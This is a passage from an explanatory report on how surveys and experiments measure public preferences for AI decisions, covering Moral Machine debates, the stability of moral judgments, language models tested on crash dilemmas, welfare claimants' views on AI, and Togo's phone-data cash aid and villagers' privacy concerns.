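In a reply published alongside Bigman and Gray's comment, Awad and colleagues pointed out that the word "kill" appeared in the first two options but not in the third. A car that treats everyone equally could also be said to "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people", which sounds much worse. Bigman and Gray had anticipated part of this objection. In a second study, of 843 Americans, the third option was that the car should decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering the feature in question. Support for equal treatment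 fell by 16 to 27 percentage points on half of the questions, but large majorities still wanted the car to ignore gender, fitness and status. The exception was the question about obeying the law, on which 53.1 per cent would spare the law-abiding.

Awad and colleagues also had unpublished data. After the thirteen dilemmas, visitors could set a slider for each feature, and the middle of the slider meant equal treatment. The table compares slider results from 585,531 people with results from the other two methods.

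| Feature | Forced choices on the site | Most common view on the sliders | Surveys with an equal-treatment option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | Favoured women | Equal treatment | 92.6% would ignore it |
| Fitness | Favoured the fit | Equal treatment | 88.8% would ignore it |
| Social status | Favoured higher status | Equal treatment | 84.7% would ignore it |
| Age | Strongly favoured the young | Favoured the young | About 80% chose equal treatment |

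The age figure in the last column comes from the first survey, with its more attractive wording, and the others come from the second.

The two sides therefore agree more than their exchange suggests. Neither method supports building a car that spares executives over homeless people, even though respondents favored executives in the forced choices. Awad and colleagues accept that those choices probably reveal a bias that users would not want a car to act on.

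The real disagreement is about age, and neither side's evidence settles it. The sliders began at a position estimated from each person's earlier choices, so they may have pulled people towards those choices, as an opening price influences what people say they would pay. Bigman and Gray asked about a general policy, which invites people to state a principle, while the site showed its users a picture of a particular child. In six studies with 719 people, Landy, Lemli and colleagues (*Moral preference reversals*) found that the way a question is asked can reverse which of two actions people judge to be more moral. Some people may have no settled view about age for either method to measure.

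### Approving of a car but not buying it

Visitors to the Moral Machine judged crashes as onlookers. Three of the researchers behind it, Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, had already found that people answer differently as buyers. *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (2016) reports their six online surveys of Americans. In the first, 76 per cent of 182 people thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice its one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. In the second, only 23 per cent approved of sacrificing the passenger to save one pedestrian.

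In another survey, people imagined riding with a relative. They still tended to rate sacrificing the passengers as moral, but their median likelihood of buying a car that would do this was 19 out of 100, compared with 50 for a car that protected its passengers at any cost. Bonnefon and colleagues call this a social dilemma because each person would like others to buy the self-sacrificing car but would prefer to ride in a protective one themselves.

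Respondents mostly opposed a law requiring every self-driving car to minimise deaths. Their median likelihood of buying a self-driving car was 59 without such a law and 21 with it. Bonnefon and colleagues warn that the law could therefore lead to more deaths if self-driving cars are generally safer than human drivers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that human drivers kill 1,000 people a year, that self-driving cars that protect their passengers would kill 100, and that ones that minimise deaths would kill 95. If the law delayed the switch from human drivers by one year, 900 more people would die, and saving five lives a year would take 180 years to make up for that.

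This argument is weakest on the size of the delay. Nobody in the surveys could buy a self-driving car, and Bonnefon and colleagues say that opinions formed so early may not last. Both the approval and the reluctance to buy are stated preferences, so hypothetical bias could affect either. The surveys also give buyers a veto that pedestrians lack, since a pedestrian can't reject a car's rule by declining to buy the car.

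### Asking the same question on another day

The Moral Machine drew its dilemmas from about 26 million possibilities, so hardly anyone saw the same one twice. The data therefore can't show whether a person would have given the same answer a week later.

Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022), in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, tested this with six dilemmas in which someone could sacrifice one person to save five. They asked 288 people, nearly all British, to judge each dilemma twice, about a week apart. Depending on the dilemma, 8 to 20 per cent switched between saying the person should act and saying they shouldn't. Few seem to have been persuaded by new reasons. Those who reported changing their mind after thinking or talking about the dilemmas accounted for less than a fifth of the changes. People who had changed their answer were also more likely to change it again when they judged the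 dilemmas a third time.

Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, used choices closer to those an AI system might make. Participants decided which of two patients should receive a kidney, in up to ten sessions over two weeks, with some pairs of patients repeated. When nearly everyone agreed about a pair, people almost always gave the same answer each time. When opinion was divided, they departed from their usual answer about 10 to 18 per cent of the time. This is well below the rate of about 41 per cent expected from someone who tossed a coin for each of twenty repetitions. The samples were small, at 19 and 52 people.

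People took longer over the answers that went against their usual choice, so carelessness doesn't seem to explain the changes. Answers changed most when the two patients were nearly equal by the person's own standards. Boerstler and colleagues also trained a separate statistical model on each session and compared the models' predictions for every possible pair of patients. In the larger study, two models of the same person made the same prediction for about 80 per cent of pairs. For a simulated person who always followed the same rules, the figure was 89 per cent, so limited data explain only part of the difference between the models' predictions.

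If the changes are random, this instability is a modest problem for an average over millions of people, because it makes an effect look smaller without reversing it. If one answer in ten were the opposite of the respondent's usual view, a true age effect of 0.61 would appear as 0.49. The instability is a bigger problem for a system that learns from one doctor or a small committee.

*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025), a larger study, found similar instability and suggested that it has more than one cause. It followed 404 people through at least three sessions of choices about who should get a kidney. On average, participants changed their answers to repeated questions 6 to 20 per cent of the time. Some gradually came to rely on fewer facts about the patients, while others varied with no clear pattern. Keswani and colleagues argue that an AI system should follow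 a change that comes from reflection and ignore one that comes from tiredness. Researchers can't tell the two apart from choices alone, so they would also have to ask people why they changed.

### What designers should do with the answers

Awad and colleagues say that public preferences should not necessarily be the main authority on ethical policy, and that the Moral Machine sample can't settle what the public prefers. But they think these preferences still matter, because people won't buy self-driving cars, or tolerate them on the road, if the rules seem abhorrent. For example, officials who decide not to give children priority should be ready to explain why, and to face a backlash when a car sacrifices a child.

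This uses public opinion as a forecast. In *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles*, Kim, Donaldson and Hooker (2019) object to using it as a moral justification. They argue that people's preference for something can't by itself show that it is right. If a society undervalues the lives of an ethnic minority, a car trained on its preferences will undervalue them too. The Moral Machine avoided this outcome by leaving race out of the dilemmas, but Kim and colleagues reply that the omission was itself an ethical choice. They also doubt a voting system that other researchers built on the same data, because adding up preferences doesn't turn them into ethical principles.

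The point about race is hard to answer. Anyone who would refuse to act on a majority's racial prejudice already accepts that some principle overrides survey results. Awad and colleagues seem to accept this in practice, since they say policymakers are extremely unlikely to let cars discriminate by social status. Surveys can still be useful even if Kim and colleagues are right, because once a principle has ruled out some options, designers have to choose among the rest and can reasonably consult public opinion.

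Before the Moral Machine results came out, Germany's Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017), a government-appointed body of philosophers, lawyers, theologians and engineers, published rules for self-driving cars. According to a summary by iMOVE, an Australian transport research organisation, the rules make any distinction based on age, gender, or physical or mental constitution "impermissible" in an unavoidable accident. This conflicts with the Moral Machine respondents' preference for sparing children. The rules match the respondents' preference for putting human life before animal life, and leave open whether a car may sacrifice a few people to save many.

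Christoph Lütge, a business ethicist on the commission, holds that "Programmers should not decide who lives and who dies", according to the Technical University of Munich's *World’s first ethical guidelines for automated driving*. The rule stops programmers from ranking people, but it can't remove the decision entirely, because even a program that always brakes in a straight line determines who is hit. The rule is attractive because nobody can know in advance that it will count against them. Bigman and Gray found that ordinary people liked this kind of rule too. In a third study, 89.9 per cent of 993 Americans preferred to allow cars that considered only the situation, such as the number of people in danger, over cars that also considered age, gender and status.

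### Using crash answers to judge language models and robots

Researchers now use the Moral Machine data to test AI systems unrelated to driving. *Building Interpretable Models for Moral Decision-Making* (2026) reports that one team put the dilemmas to 52 language models and another translated 1,000 similar dilemmas into over 100 languages. *SimBench* (2025) includes the data in a test of whether models can simulate people. It gives the model a dilemma and instructs it to answer as a user of the Moral Machine website.

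Larger models come closer to the human results. *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026) describes the improvement as a power law, in which multiplying a model's size by a given factor always reduces the gap by about the same proportion. The paper calls this better alignment with human moral preferences. But a model that matched the results perfectly would reproduce the forced choices of a young and mostly male group of internet users, including the preference for sparing high-status people that the same users rejected on the sliders.

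Models can also match the direction of human preferences while exaggerating their strength. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, reports that models tend to make the same choice almost every time on questions that divide people. If 75 per cent of people would spare a younger group over an older one, a model that always does so agrees with the majority but gives the other 25 per cent no influence.

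*Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients* (Ng and Kasneci, 2026) moved the dilemmas from cars to robots that help people in homes, schools and public places. The robot chooses whom to help first, rather than whom to kill. In one scenario it can evacuate either one wheelchair user or a group of three from a hotel, and in another it rebooks a ticket for either a celebrity or an ordinary traveller. Ng and Kasneci put nine scenarios to four language models in English, Chinese, Japanese and Spanish, collecting 57,600 decisions. They checked whether the models' preferences put the United States, China, Japan and Mexico in the same order as the Moral Machine results did.

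The models mostly did not reproduce the differences between people in different countries. They tracked these differences nearly twice as well in the Western languages as in Chinese and Japanese. They often favored the larger group so consistently that differences between countries disappeared. Asking the models to reason first sometimes made the match worse, and giving them contrasting examples from different cultures improved it most.

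These results show that the models respond weakly to culture. Whether that is a mistake depends on whether people's answers about crashes carry over to other decisions. Ng and Kasneci acknowledge the danger of moving a benchmark from one setting to another. They assume only that countries will keep the same order in how strongly people favour the young, not that the preference will be as strong when a robot hands out help as when a car kills. That assumption is plausible for the preference for larger groups, but doubtful for the preference for higher status. In a crash the victims differ only in who they are, while people waiting for help also differ in how urgently they need it and how long they have waited. A robot that ignored the celebrity's fame in every country would not reproduce the differences between countries found in the Moral Machine, but most people would probably think it had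 behaved well.

There is some evidence that people also favour the young in decisions unrelated to car crashes. The people in IDinsight's survey strongly favoured young children when choosing programs for their community, but hardly at all when saying what they would pay for medicine. The Moral Machine results could give the designers of the X-ray program a reason to consider a lower threshold for children, but the designers would have to ask the clinic's patients whether they want one.

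## Welfare decisions by AI: claimants and non-claimants in the US and UK

Governments have begun using AI to help decide who receives welfare benefits and to flag claims that look fraudulent. This could speed up decisions, which matters to people who can't pay the rent until the money arrives, but people entitled to benefits could be denied them. Amsterdam piloted Smart Check, a program that scored each application for risk and sent those with high scores to staff for investigation. It disproportionately flagged immigrants, women and parents, according to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Automatically disadvantaged?* (2025), and the city suspended it in 2025.

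Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2025), in *Heterogeneous preferences and asymmetric insights for AI use among welfare claimants*, measured how many extra mistakes people would accept for faster welfare decisions by AI. Their three studies covered 3,249 people on Prolific, which pays people to answer surveys. Unlike the Moral Machine, which Bonnefon and Rahwan also worked on, these studies separated claimants, whom the AI would judge, from non-claimants.

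### Two tradeoff rates and a gap

The first study had 987 participants, who matched the US population in age, sex and ethnicity. About a fifth were welfare claimants. They read that public servants took eight weeks to decide a claim, while an AI program would be one to six weeks faster but make 5 to 30 per cent more false rejections (refusals of people who qualify). Participants rated their preference for each of the 36 combinations of speed and error on a scale from 0 (definitely a public servant) to 100 (definitely the AI program).

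The second study had 1,462 participants in the UK, about half of them receiving Universal Credit, a benefit for people on low incomes. Officials took four weeks, while the AI program was up to three weeks faster but made up to 20 per cent more false rejections. The study used 20 combinations of speed and false rejections. In both studies, about half the participants answered for themselves and the others answered from the opposite group's point of view.

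Among those who answered for themselves, saving one week made up for 2.4 percentage points of extra false rejections in the US and 5 in the UK. These tradeoff rates are again one weight divided by another. The weights below are invented, but they produce the US rate:

Willingness = baseline + (3.6 × weeks saved) − (1.5 × extra false rejections)

3.6 ÷ 1.5 = 2.4

The British participants look twice as tolerant of mistakes, but a week was a quarter of their wait and only an eighth of the American one. For each 1 per cent of the wait saved, the two rates are almost the same:

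US: 2.4 ÷ 12.5 ≈ 0.19

UK: 5 ÷ 25 = 0.20

A tradeoff rate shows when two AI programs are equally attractive, but not whether people want either of them. When the program in the UK study was as fast and accurate as officials, average willingness was 45.4, slightly on the officials' side of the midpoint. At the UK rate, a program one week faster and 5 points less accurate would score about the same. Dong and colleagues conclude that the public generally tolerates modest losses of accuracy for faster decisions. That is true of how people trade speed against accuracy, but the average British participant would still have leaned towards an official over this faster, less accurate program.

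Averaged over all the combinations, claimants in the US were 5.9 points less willing than non-claimants to let the AI decide, on the 0 to 100 scale. In the UK, they were 5.7 points less willing. The US gap ranged from almost nothing to about 13 points. With the invented weights above, about four extra percentage points of false rejections would lower willingness by 5.9 points.

A survey of the whole public can easily miss a gap of this size. Take a program that non-claimants rate at 52 on average and claimants at 46, in a public that is one-fifth claimants:

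(0.8 × 52) + (0.2 × 46) = 50.8

A government that treated any average above 50 as approval would adopt the program, even though the claimants the program judges lean against it. The claimants' average would have to fall to 42 before the public's average dropped from 50.8 to 50. Surveying more people would only make the estimate of the public's average more precise. The government would have to look at claimants separately to see the disagreement.

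Paid volunteers on a website may not be typical claimants, but a survey with a better sample had similar results. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *How do people feel about AI?* (2025) surveyed 3,513 people from a randomly recruited UK panel, some of them by telephone. People on lower incomes saw less net benefit in AI than richer people, even after the researchers allowed for other differences. Concern about AI assessing eligibility for benefits rose from 44 per cent of the public to 59 per cent in two years. Only 18 per cent had heard of this use, so most people were judging something they had just learned about.

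### Guessing what claimants want

Dong and colleagues tested whether people can imagine the other group's point of view, as an official who can't survey claimants might try to do. In the US study, some non-claimants imagined that they were applying for a benefit, and some claimants considered an application by someone else in their city. Compared with the answers each group gave for itself, non-claimants overestimated claimants' willingness to let the AI decide by 6.4 points, and claimants underestimated non-claimants' willingness by 4.8 points.

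These errors are about as large as the gap itself. Non-claimants who imagined applying gave nearly the same average answers as those who thought about a stranger's application. Claimants did little better in this study, since their guesses about non-claimants were only about one point above their own group's answers.

The result also suggests that the wording of the question explains little of the 5.9-point gap between claimants and non-claimants. Claimants were judging their own application and non-claimants someone else's, but non-claimants answered both versions in much the same way.

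In the UK study, participants earned an extra 3 pence for each guess within 5 points of the other group's true average. Non-claimants still overestimated claimants' willingness by 4.2 points. Claimants underestimated non-claimants' willingness by 0.9 points, which could be due to chance. The total bonus was at most 60 pence, a weak incentive, but it was the same for both groups. Non-claimants who had claimed other benefits, knew claimants or expected to claim soon were not detectably better at guessing than other non-claimants.

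The British study is stronger evidence than the US study that claimants understand non-claimants better than non-claimants understand them, because Dong and colleagues registered their prediction about non-claimants before running it. They did not register the US study in advance, and the two groups' errors in that study were similar in size. An earlier version of the paper, *False Consensus Biases AI Against Vulnerable Stakeholders* (2024), described non-claimants as having "no insights" into claimants' preferences. The published version is rightly more cautious, since British non-claimants did guess that claimants would be a little less willing than they were themselves.

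Professional experience may not help much either. *Development Experts and Their Biases* (2014), a blog post, quotes a World Bank report that compared Bank staff's predictions with the views of poor people in Nairobi. Forty-two per cent of staff predicted that most poor people there would agree that vaccines are risky because they can cause sterilisation. Only 11 per cent of the poor people surveyed agreed. Staff in country offices did no better than those at headquarters, and neither did staff who worked on poverty.

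Many of the Bank's staff overestimated poor people's suspicion of a medicine, while non-claimants underestimated claimants' suspicion of AI. An official therefore can't correct for the bias by assuming that affected people are always warier than they seem. The same problem would arise at the X-ray clinic if the developers asked nurses how many wasted journeys their patients would accept, because the nurses might be wrong even if they knew the patients well.

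### Choosing between two AI programs

In the third study, Dong and colleagues asked 800 Americans, half of them claimants, to choose between two AI programs in each of 30 pairs, with no option of an official. As the baseline, officials took 40 working days and wrongly rejected 30 per cent of qualified applicants. The programs were up to 50 per cent faster and made up to 50 per cent more false rejections. The study specified that 10 per cent more meant a rise from 30 to 33 per cent. The first two studies had given no starting rate, so participants could have read "10 per cent more" in different ways, and the rates of 2.4 and 5 percentage points are less exact than they look.

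The table gives average effects for the 402 people who answered for themselves. Each figure is the change in the probability of choosing a program, compared with a program that matches officials on that feature.

| Change in the program | Claimants | Non-claimants |
|---|---|---|
| 10% more false rejections | −0.12 | −0.11 |
| 30% more false rejections | −0.35 | −0.39 |
| 50% more false rejections | −0.58 | −0.64 |
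| 10% shorter wait | +0.01 | +0.06 |
| 30% shorter wait | +0.07 | +0.12 |
| 50% shorter wait | +0.11 | +0.19 |

Claimants judged AI more harshly than non-claimants in the first two studies, but here they minded large increases in errors slightly less. The groups did not clearly differ at the two smallest increases. They differed more on speed, to which claimants gave about half as much weight as non-claimants did. Dong and colleagues write in their discussion that claimants were more averse to AI programs "and their mistakes", but the claim about mistakes doesn't fit this study's results.

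Dong and colleagues divide the effect of speed by the effect of accuracy and calculate that, for each 1 per cent cut in the wait, claimants would tolerate 0.2 per cent more false rejections and non-claimants 0.3 per cent more. If a program halved the wait, claimants would therefore accept a false rejection rate of 33 per cent and non-claimants 34.5 per cent.

Even the claimants' lower figure may exaggerate their willingness to trade. People who always choose the more accurate program, and use speed only to break ties, would never accept one extra false rejection for a faster decision. But if all six error levels are equally common, two programs tie on accuracy about one time in six. Speed would therefore have about a sixth of the effect of accuracy, a ratio of 0.17. The claimants' ratio, using the 50 per cent rows of the table, is 0.19. As a group, they answered much like people who refuse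 the trade altogether, such as the never-switchers in Ghana and Kenya. The averages can't show whether many individuals did so, but a government should hesitate before telling claimants that they agreed to 33 per cent.

Surprisingly, claimants cared less than non-claimants about a shorter wait. Dong and colleagues suggest that claimants may care about other things that the survey left out. The sample may also be part of the reason, because people who already receive a benefit are no longer waiting for it. The UK study asked participants whether they were receiving Universal Credit, so it would have counted people whom officials had wrongly refused as non-claimants, even though they know most about the harm a false rejection does.

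When non-claimants guessed what claimants would choose, their answers implied a ratio of 0.4, twice the claimants' own. Claimants' guesses about non-claimants implied 0.3, which was correct. But claimants misjudged the effect of accuracy more than non-claimants did. They underestimated its effect on non-claimants' choices by 8 percentage points on average, while non-claimants overestimated its effect on claimants' choices by about 5. Non-claimants also overestimated the effect of speed by about 8 points, while claimants made no significant error on speed.

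### Objecting to AI or to its mistakes

A government would respond differently to these two objections, because more accurate software would satisfy claimants who object only to the number of mistakes, but not any who object to having a machine judge them.

The third study can't show whether claimants object to AI itself or care less about speed, because every option was an AI program. In the first study, the US gap between claimants and non-claimants was widest when the program was only slightly faster and slightly less accurate than officials. This suggests that claimants object partly to AI itself, since people who dislike AI would be less willing to use it even when it made few extra mistakes. The evidence isn't conclusive, because both groups give low scores to a program that makes many mistakes, which leaves less room for a gap. Claimants are probably both more reluctant than non-claimants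 to let AI decide and less interested in the speed it offers.

Dong and colleagues told some of the UK participants that claimants could appeal to public servants, which might help if people object to AI having the last word. Participants believed that claimants could appeal, but this did not significantly change their willingness to let the AI decide. The estimated effect was about a third of the size of the gap between claimants and non-claimants. The margin of error allows for an effect more than twice as large as the estimate, so appeals may have helped a little.

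Appeals look more valuable in other research. In the Ada Lovelace Institute's survey, 65 per cent of people said that appeal procedures would make them more comfortable with AI. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026), in *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, asked 1,919 American job seekers to choose between pairs of hiring systems. A right to have a person review a rejection raised the probability of choosing a system by 16 percentage points. The job seekers saw systems with and without an appeal side by side, whereas each participant in the UK study saw only one version. People can give much weight to a feature in a direct comparison that they would hardly notice on its own. Real claimants, like the participants in the UK study, usually see only one system.

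Having a person make the final decision mattered more to job seekers than being able to appeal. They were 27 percentage points more likely to choose a system if a person made the final decision, about the same effect as cutting wrongful rejections from 30 to 10 per cent. Wang and colleagues caution that such effects are not tradeoff rates. Still, the result is hard to explain if applicants care only about the number of mistakes.

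Wang and colleagues also found that job seekers valued an appeal about equally whether the system wrongly rejected 10 or 30 per cent of qualified applicants. They take this as a sign that people value the right to appeal partly for its own sake. But appeals could correct three times as many mistakes at the higher rate, and the job seekers may have failed to account for this, as respondents did in the survey about saving birds from oil ponds. They were not told how often appeals succeeded, which makes it harder to distinguish the two explanations.

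### Advertising food benefits to Spanish speakers

The general public may have a better claim to be heard on tradeoffs about how to divide help between groups. In *Popular Support for Balancing Equity and Efficiency in Resource Allocation*, Koenecke, Giannella and colleagues (2023) studied one such case, GetCalFresh, a website run by the non-profit Code for America. It helps Californians apply for food benefits and finds many of them through Google advertisements. In San Diego County, 23 per cent of adults below the poverty line mainly spoke Spanish, but under Google's default settings only about 7 per cent of applications came from Spanish speakers, who cost more to reach.

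The researchers ran advertisements in both languages to find out what the same daily budget could achieve:

| Share of budget on English advertisements | English-speaking applicants | Spanish-speaking applicants | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 36 | 3 | 39 |
| 80% | 30 | 5 | 35 |
| 0% | 7 | 13 | 20 |

They then surveyed 1,532 Democrats and Republicans, showing each person pairs of options like these with one of five cost differences. Two of the cost differences were based on the advertising experiments, and three were invented. With the two based on the experiments, 26 to 27 per cent of Democrats and 46 to 48 per cent of Republicans most preferred the option with the highest total number of applicants. Most people in both parties would therefore accept a lower total to reach more Spanish speakers.

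The answer reversed when the question was about individuals. Most people in both parties chose to recruit several English speakers (three or six, depending on the version) over one Spanish speaker. Koenecke and colleagues argue that the choice between whole budgets is the better guide, because it is the decision GetCalFresh faces. Many people preferred a middle option, which they would not do if each additional applicant from a group had the same value to them. A single tradeoff rate can't describe the view of someone who thinks it important to raise the Spanish-speaking share from 8 to 23 per cent but sees no reason to go further.

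The reversal may also have a simpler cause, which is that the two questions posed different tradeoffs. By the figures in the table, moving the whole budget to Spanish advertisements gains 10 Spanish speakers and loses 29 English speakers, or about three lost for each one gained. The matching question about individuals used a much less favourable ratio of six to one. The researchers had also told respondents about the 23 per cent figure, which may have made options near it look like the right answer. Koenecke and colleagues acknowledge that people may have chosen what they thought would please the researchers, or sided with the smaller group because it was smaller.

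GetCalFresh changed its advertising to bring the Spanish-speaking share roughly into line with the poverty figures. Public opinion favoured a disadvantaged minority here, whereas in the welfare AI studies averaging the public's answers would have hidden the views of one. But Koenecke and colleagues lacked the resources to translate the survey into Spanish or aim it at people who receive food benefits, though a few respondents belonged to these groups. Most respondents stood to lose nothing under any option. Those who lose are poor English speakers who never see an advertisement, and nobody has compared their view of a fair share with that of the Spanish speakers who gain.

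## Cash aid targeted with phone data in Togo

The claimants in the US and UK studies judged imaginary programs. In Togo, a West African country of about 8 million people, a real AI system selected who would receive cash, and researchers later asked villagers how they felt about the kind of data it used.

The government launched Novissi, an emergency aid programme, in April 2020, after lockdowns stopped many people from working. It had no record of who was poor, so it first used the occupations listed in voter registrations to pay informal workers around the capital, Lomé. About 510,000 people received money. The government then wanted to reach the rural poor. It and the charity GiveDirectly found enough money for about 57,000 of the 580,000 people in the poorest districts, according to Innovations for Poverty Action's *Using Mobile Phone and Satellite Data to Target Emergency Cash Transfers*.

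### From phone records to payments

In *Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid*, Aiken, Bellue and colleagues (2022) describe how they helped choose the recipients. They first used a model to estimate the wealth of every 2.4-kilometre square of the country from satellite images, then averaged the estimates within each of Togo's 397 cantons, its smallest districts. The government chose to pay people in the poorest 100 cantons.

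To find the poorest people in those cantons, the researchers needed examples to train a second model. In September 2020, interviewers phoned people there and completed 8,915 usable surveys. A 40-minute call was too short to ask about spending on the hundreds of items needed to measure consumption, so the researchers estimated it from twelve facts about each household's members and possessions, using a formula called a proxy means test. In an earlier face-to-face survey, the formula had explained 48 per cent of the variation in consumption.

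Next, the researchers matched each person's estimated consumption to their phone records. The records showed when, where and for how long people called, whom they contacted, and how they used mobile money (cash that people hold and send by phone), but not what anyone said. The model learned which patterns went with poverty, and it relied heavily on where people made their calls. It then scored all of the country's roughly 5.7 million subscribers. People in the 100 cantons who registered and scored low enough received payments through their phones. GiveDirectly puts the number paid at over 140,000.

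The budget covered 29 per cent of those who registered. Aiken and colleagues therefore measured the share of the poorest 29 per cent that each method would miss, called its exclusion error. They also simulated a national programme, using consumption data from the earlier survey.

| Method | Exclusion error, 100 poorest cantons | Exclusion error, national simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Phone records and machine learning | 53% | 50% |
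| Poorest occupation first | 59% | 48% |
| Poorest prefectures (larger districts) first | 61% | 55% |
| Poorest cantons first | 67% | 52% |
| Lowest spending on calls and texts | 68% | 60% |
| Random choice | 70% | 71% |
| Informal workers, as in Lomé | 78% | 76% |
| Proxy means test for every household | Not tested | 37% |

In a group of 1,000 people with 290 payments to give out, the model would reach 136 of the poorest 290, and the other 154 payments would go to people who were less poor. Paying the poorest prefectures first would reach 113 of the poorest 290, and paying informal workers would reach 64, fewer than a lottery would. A proxy means test for everyone would do better than the model, but Togo had no register of households and no time to build one.

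Aiken and colleagues report that the model made 4 to 21 per cent fewer exclusion errors than the geographic methods. The 4 per cent comes from the national simulation. In the 100 cantons where the government used the model, the reduction was 13 to 21 per cent, but the researchers measured errors there against the proxy means test, not consumption. The formula they built specifically for rural areas explained only 17 per cent of the variation in consumption. The 53 per cent therefore shows how well the model reproduced a rough estimate of poverty, and the model could have missed a larger share of the people who consumed least.

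### Value choices in the design

The first value choice was what to count as need. The Lomé payments went to people likely to have lost work, while the rural payments went to people with the lowest estimated consumption. A trader whose income had collapsed could qualify under the first definition but not the second. Another option is to pay the people who would gain most. In *Targeting Impact Versus Deprivation*, Haushofer et al. (2022) studied a cash programme in Kenya and found that paying only the most deprived was generally not the best way to raise total welfare, even for a planner who cared strongly about the poor.

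The choice of error measure also reflects values. An exclusion error counts the same whether the model misses someone living on 50 cents a day or someone just below the $1.18 cutoff. Many of the people paid by mistake were also poor, since 76 per cent of those surveyed fell below the international poverty line of $1.90.

Aiken and colleagues also used a second measure that does distinguish degrees of poverty. It adds up each person's welfare, U, from their consumption, y, and any payment, b:

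U = (y + b)^(1 − ρ) ÷ (1 − ρ)

The number ρ sets how much more a dollar matters to a poorer person. The researchers set it at 3, a value they took from an earlier study rather than from people in Togo. This makes a small payment worth 1/y³ per dollar, so a dollar for someone living on $1 a day counts eight times as much as a dollar for someone living on $2. Under the equity weights that divide by income, it would count twice as much.

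People without phones could not receive payments, because the government had no other quick way to send money. In the 2018–19 survey, 71 per cent of rural men but only 33 per cent of rural women owned a phone. Aiken and colleagues found that the model was no more likely to wrongly exclude women than men, but they tested this only on heads of households with active phone numbers, which left out the women most at risk of exclusion.

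Innovations for Poverty Action points out that someone without a phone could buy a cheap SIM card and register on a neighbour's phone. A card bought for that purpose would have been little help, because the model could score only SIM cards used to call or text between March and September 2020. About 27 per cent of registrations came from numbers with no recorded calls or texts in that period.

Even people with phones faced obstacles other than the model. About 40 per cent of registered voters in the eligible cantons tried to sign up, and 72 per cent of those who tried succeeded, after four attempts on average. Roughly seven in ten voters therefore could not receive the aid, regardless of the model's prediction.

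### What villagers wanted to keep private

Who should be able to see the phone records was another question of values. For *Expanding Perspectives on Data Privacy* (Kahn, Pere and colleagues, 2024), researchers interviewed 124 people in rural Togo between 2021 and 2023, 32 of them specifically about privacy. Two of the paper's five authors, Aiken and Blumenstock, had also helped build the Novissi model.

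The 32 participants lived in three villages that the researchers chose for their differences in region, language, ethnicity and experience of Novissi. Local development committees helped find men and women of different ages. Fifteen participants had received Novissi money, thirteen had registered but not been paid, and four had never registered. Most were farmers, and none had gone beyond middle school.

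The researchers needed three attempts to find questions that worked. In the first round, by phone, they asked how people would feel if various organisations saw their records, but many people did not know what the records contained, and some thought they included the content of calls. In the second round, the researchers used pictures, which solved that problem, but many people still could not imagine good or bad uses for the data. In the third round, the researchers began by asking what people would not want others to know, and from whom they would hide it.

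People mostly wanted to hide money matters from those close to them. Without prompting, 14 of the 32 mentioned shame, 9 mentioned jealousy and 6 mentioned losing control over their own money. A 38-year-old woman whom the paper calls Abide had once been unable to feed her family for three days, and had told only her brother-in-law. Others hid success because they feared a jealous neighbour might use witchcraft against them. One woman hid her earnings from her husband, who she said would drink the money away and beat her.

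Few of these people minded the government knowing the same things. Abide said she would feel no shame because officials "are not here so they won't talk about you", and she hoped they might help. Privacy experts mostly worry about distant and powerful organisations, which could track people, identify them from supposedly anonymous records, or use aid data to find political opponents. Only one villager, a 60-year-old man, clearly shared this fear, saying that "he who has a phone has nowhere to hide".

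Experts who worry about central power might propose giving the data to a village elder, but many villagers wanted to hide it from people like village elders. Under Novissi, both the government and GiveDirectly received only a list of eligible people, not their phone records or poverty scores. This protects people's data from officials, but it doesn't help a woman whose husband reads the payment message on a shared phone.

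Still, villagers and experts may disagree less about values than about what the government is likely to do. The researchers read thirteen people four scenarios in which the government used phone records, two helpful and two harmful. Everyone accepted using the records to give money to the poor and rejected using them to force poor people to work. Experts would mostly agree, but they fear that a government will collect data for the first purpose and later use it for the second. The researchers did not ask how likely people thought that was. Some villagers may also have been reluctant to criticise the government, because the interviewers had arrived through local leaders, many interviews took place in public, and people often assumed the researchers worked for Novissi.

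Ten of the thirteen also questioned whether phone data would give the right answer. One woman pointed out that the money in someone's mobile account may belong to somebody else. She had never seen the model, but her criticism applied to one of the kinds of data it used.

A choice experiment could easily have missed all of this, because its designers must decide in advance which features to vary. Designers who had read the expert literature would probably have chosen things like consent, encryption and how long the government keeps the data, and no option would have mentioned a husband or a jealous neighbour. Open interviews let people name the features themselves.

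These interviews cannot measure how common a concern is or how much people would give up to avoid it. The eighteen people who did not mention shame may feel it too, and nobody asked Abide whether she would accept a less accurate programme that kept her poverty secret. Researchers could use interviews like these to choose which features to include in a choice experiment, then run the experiment to measure the tradeoff rates.

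### The values implied by an aid policy

Aid programmes can also reveal the values of whoever designed them. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025), in *What Do Policies Value?*, infer a policy's tradeoff rates from its decisions, much as other economists infer travellers' values from the boats they take. The difficulty is that a policy may put a household first either because it values that household more or because the household would gain more from the money. Björkegren and colleagues separate the two by writing the value of paying a household as:

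Value = household's weight × (fixed value of being paid + sum of each outcome's weight × the gain in that outcome)

The method first estimates how much each kind of household gains, then searches for the weights that would make the policy's actual ranking of households the best one.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a programme can pay only one of two households and that consumption is all that matters. Household A is indigenous and would consume 30 pesos more. Household B is not and would consume 10 pesos more. If the programme pays A, then:

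A's weight × 30 > B's weight × 10

so A's weight is more than a third of B's. The decision looks like favouritism towards indigenous households, but a programme that valued A only half as much as B would have made it too. Another decision can set an upper limit. If the programme passes over a different indigenous household that would gain 12 pesos to pay one like B, then indigenous households have less than 10/12, or 83 per cent, of the weight of others. The two decisions together put the figure between 33 and 83 per cent.

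With thousands of households, no set of weights fits every decision, so Björkegren and colleagues use the logit formula to find the best fit. Separating the weights on people from the weights on outcomes requires facts that affect how much a household gains but aren't themselves a reason to favour it. They use details such as the number of women aged 20 to 34.

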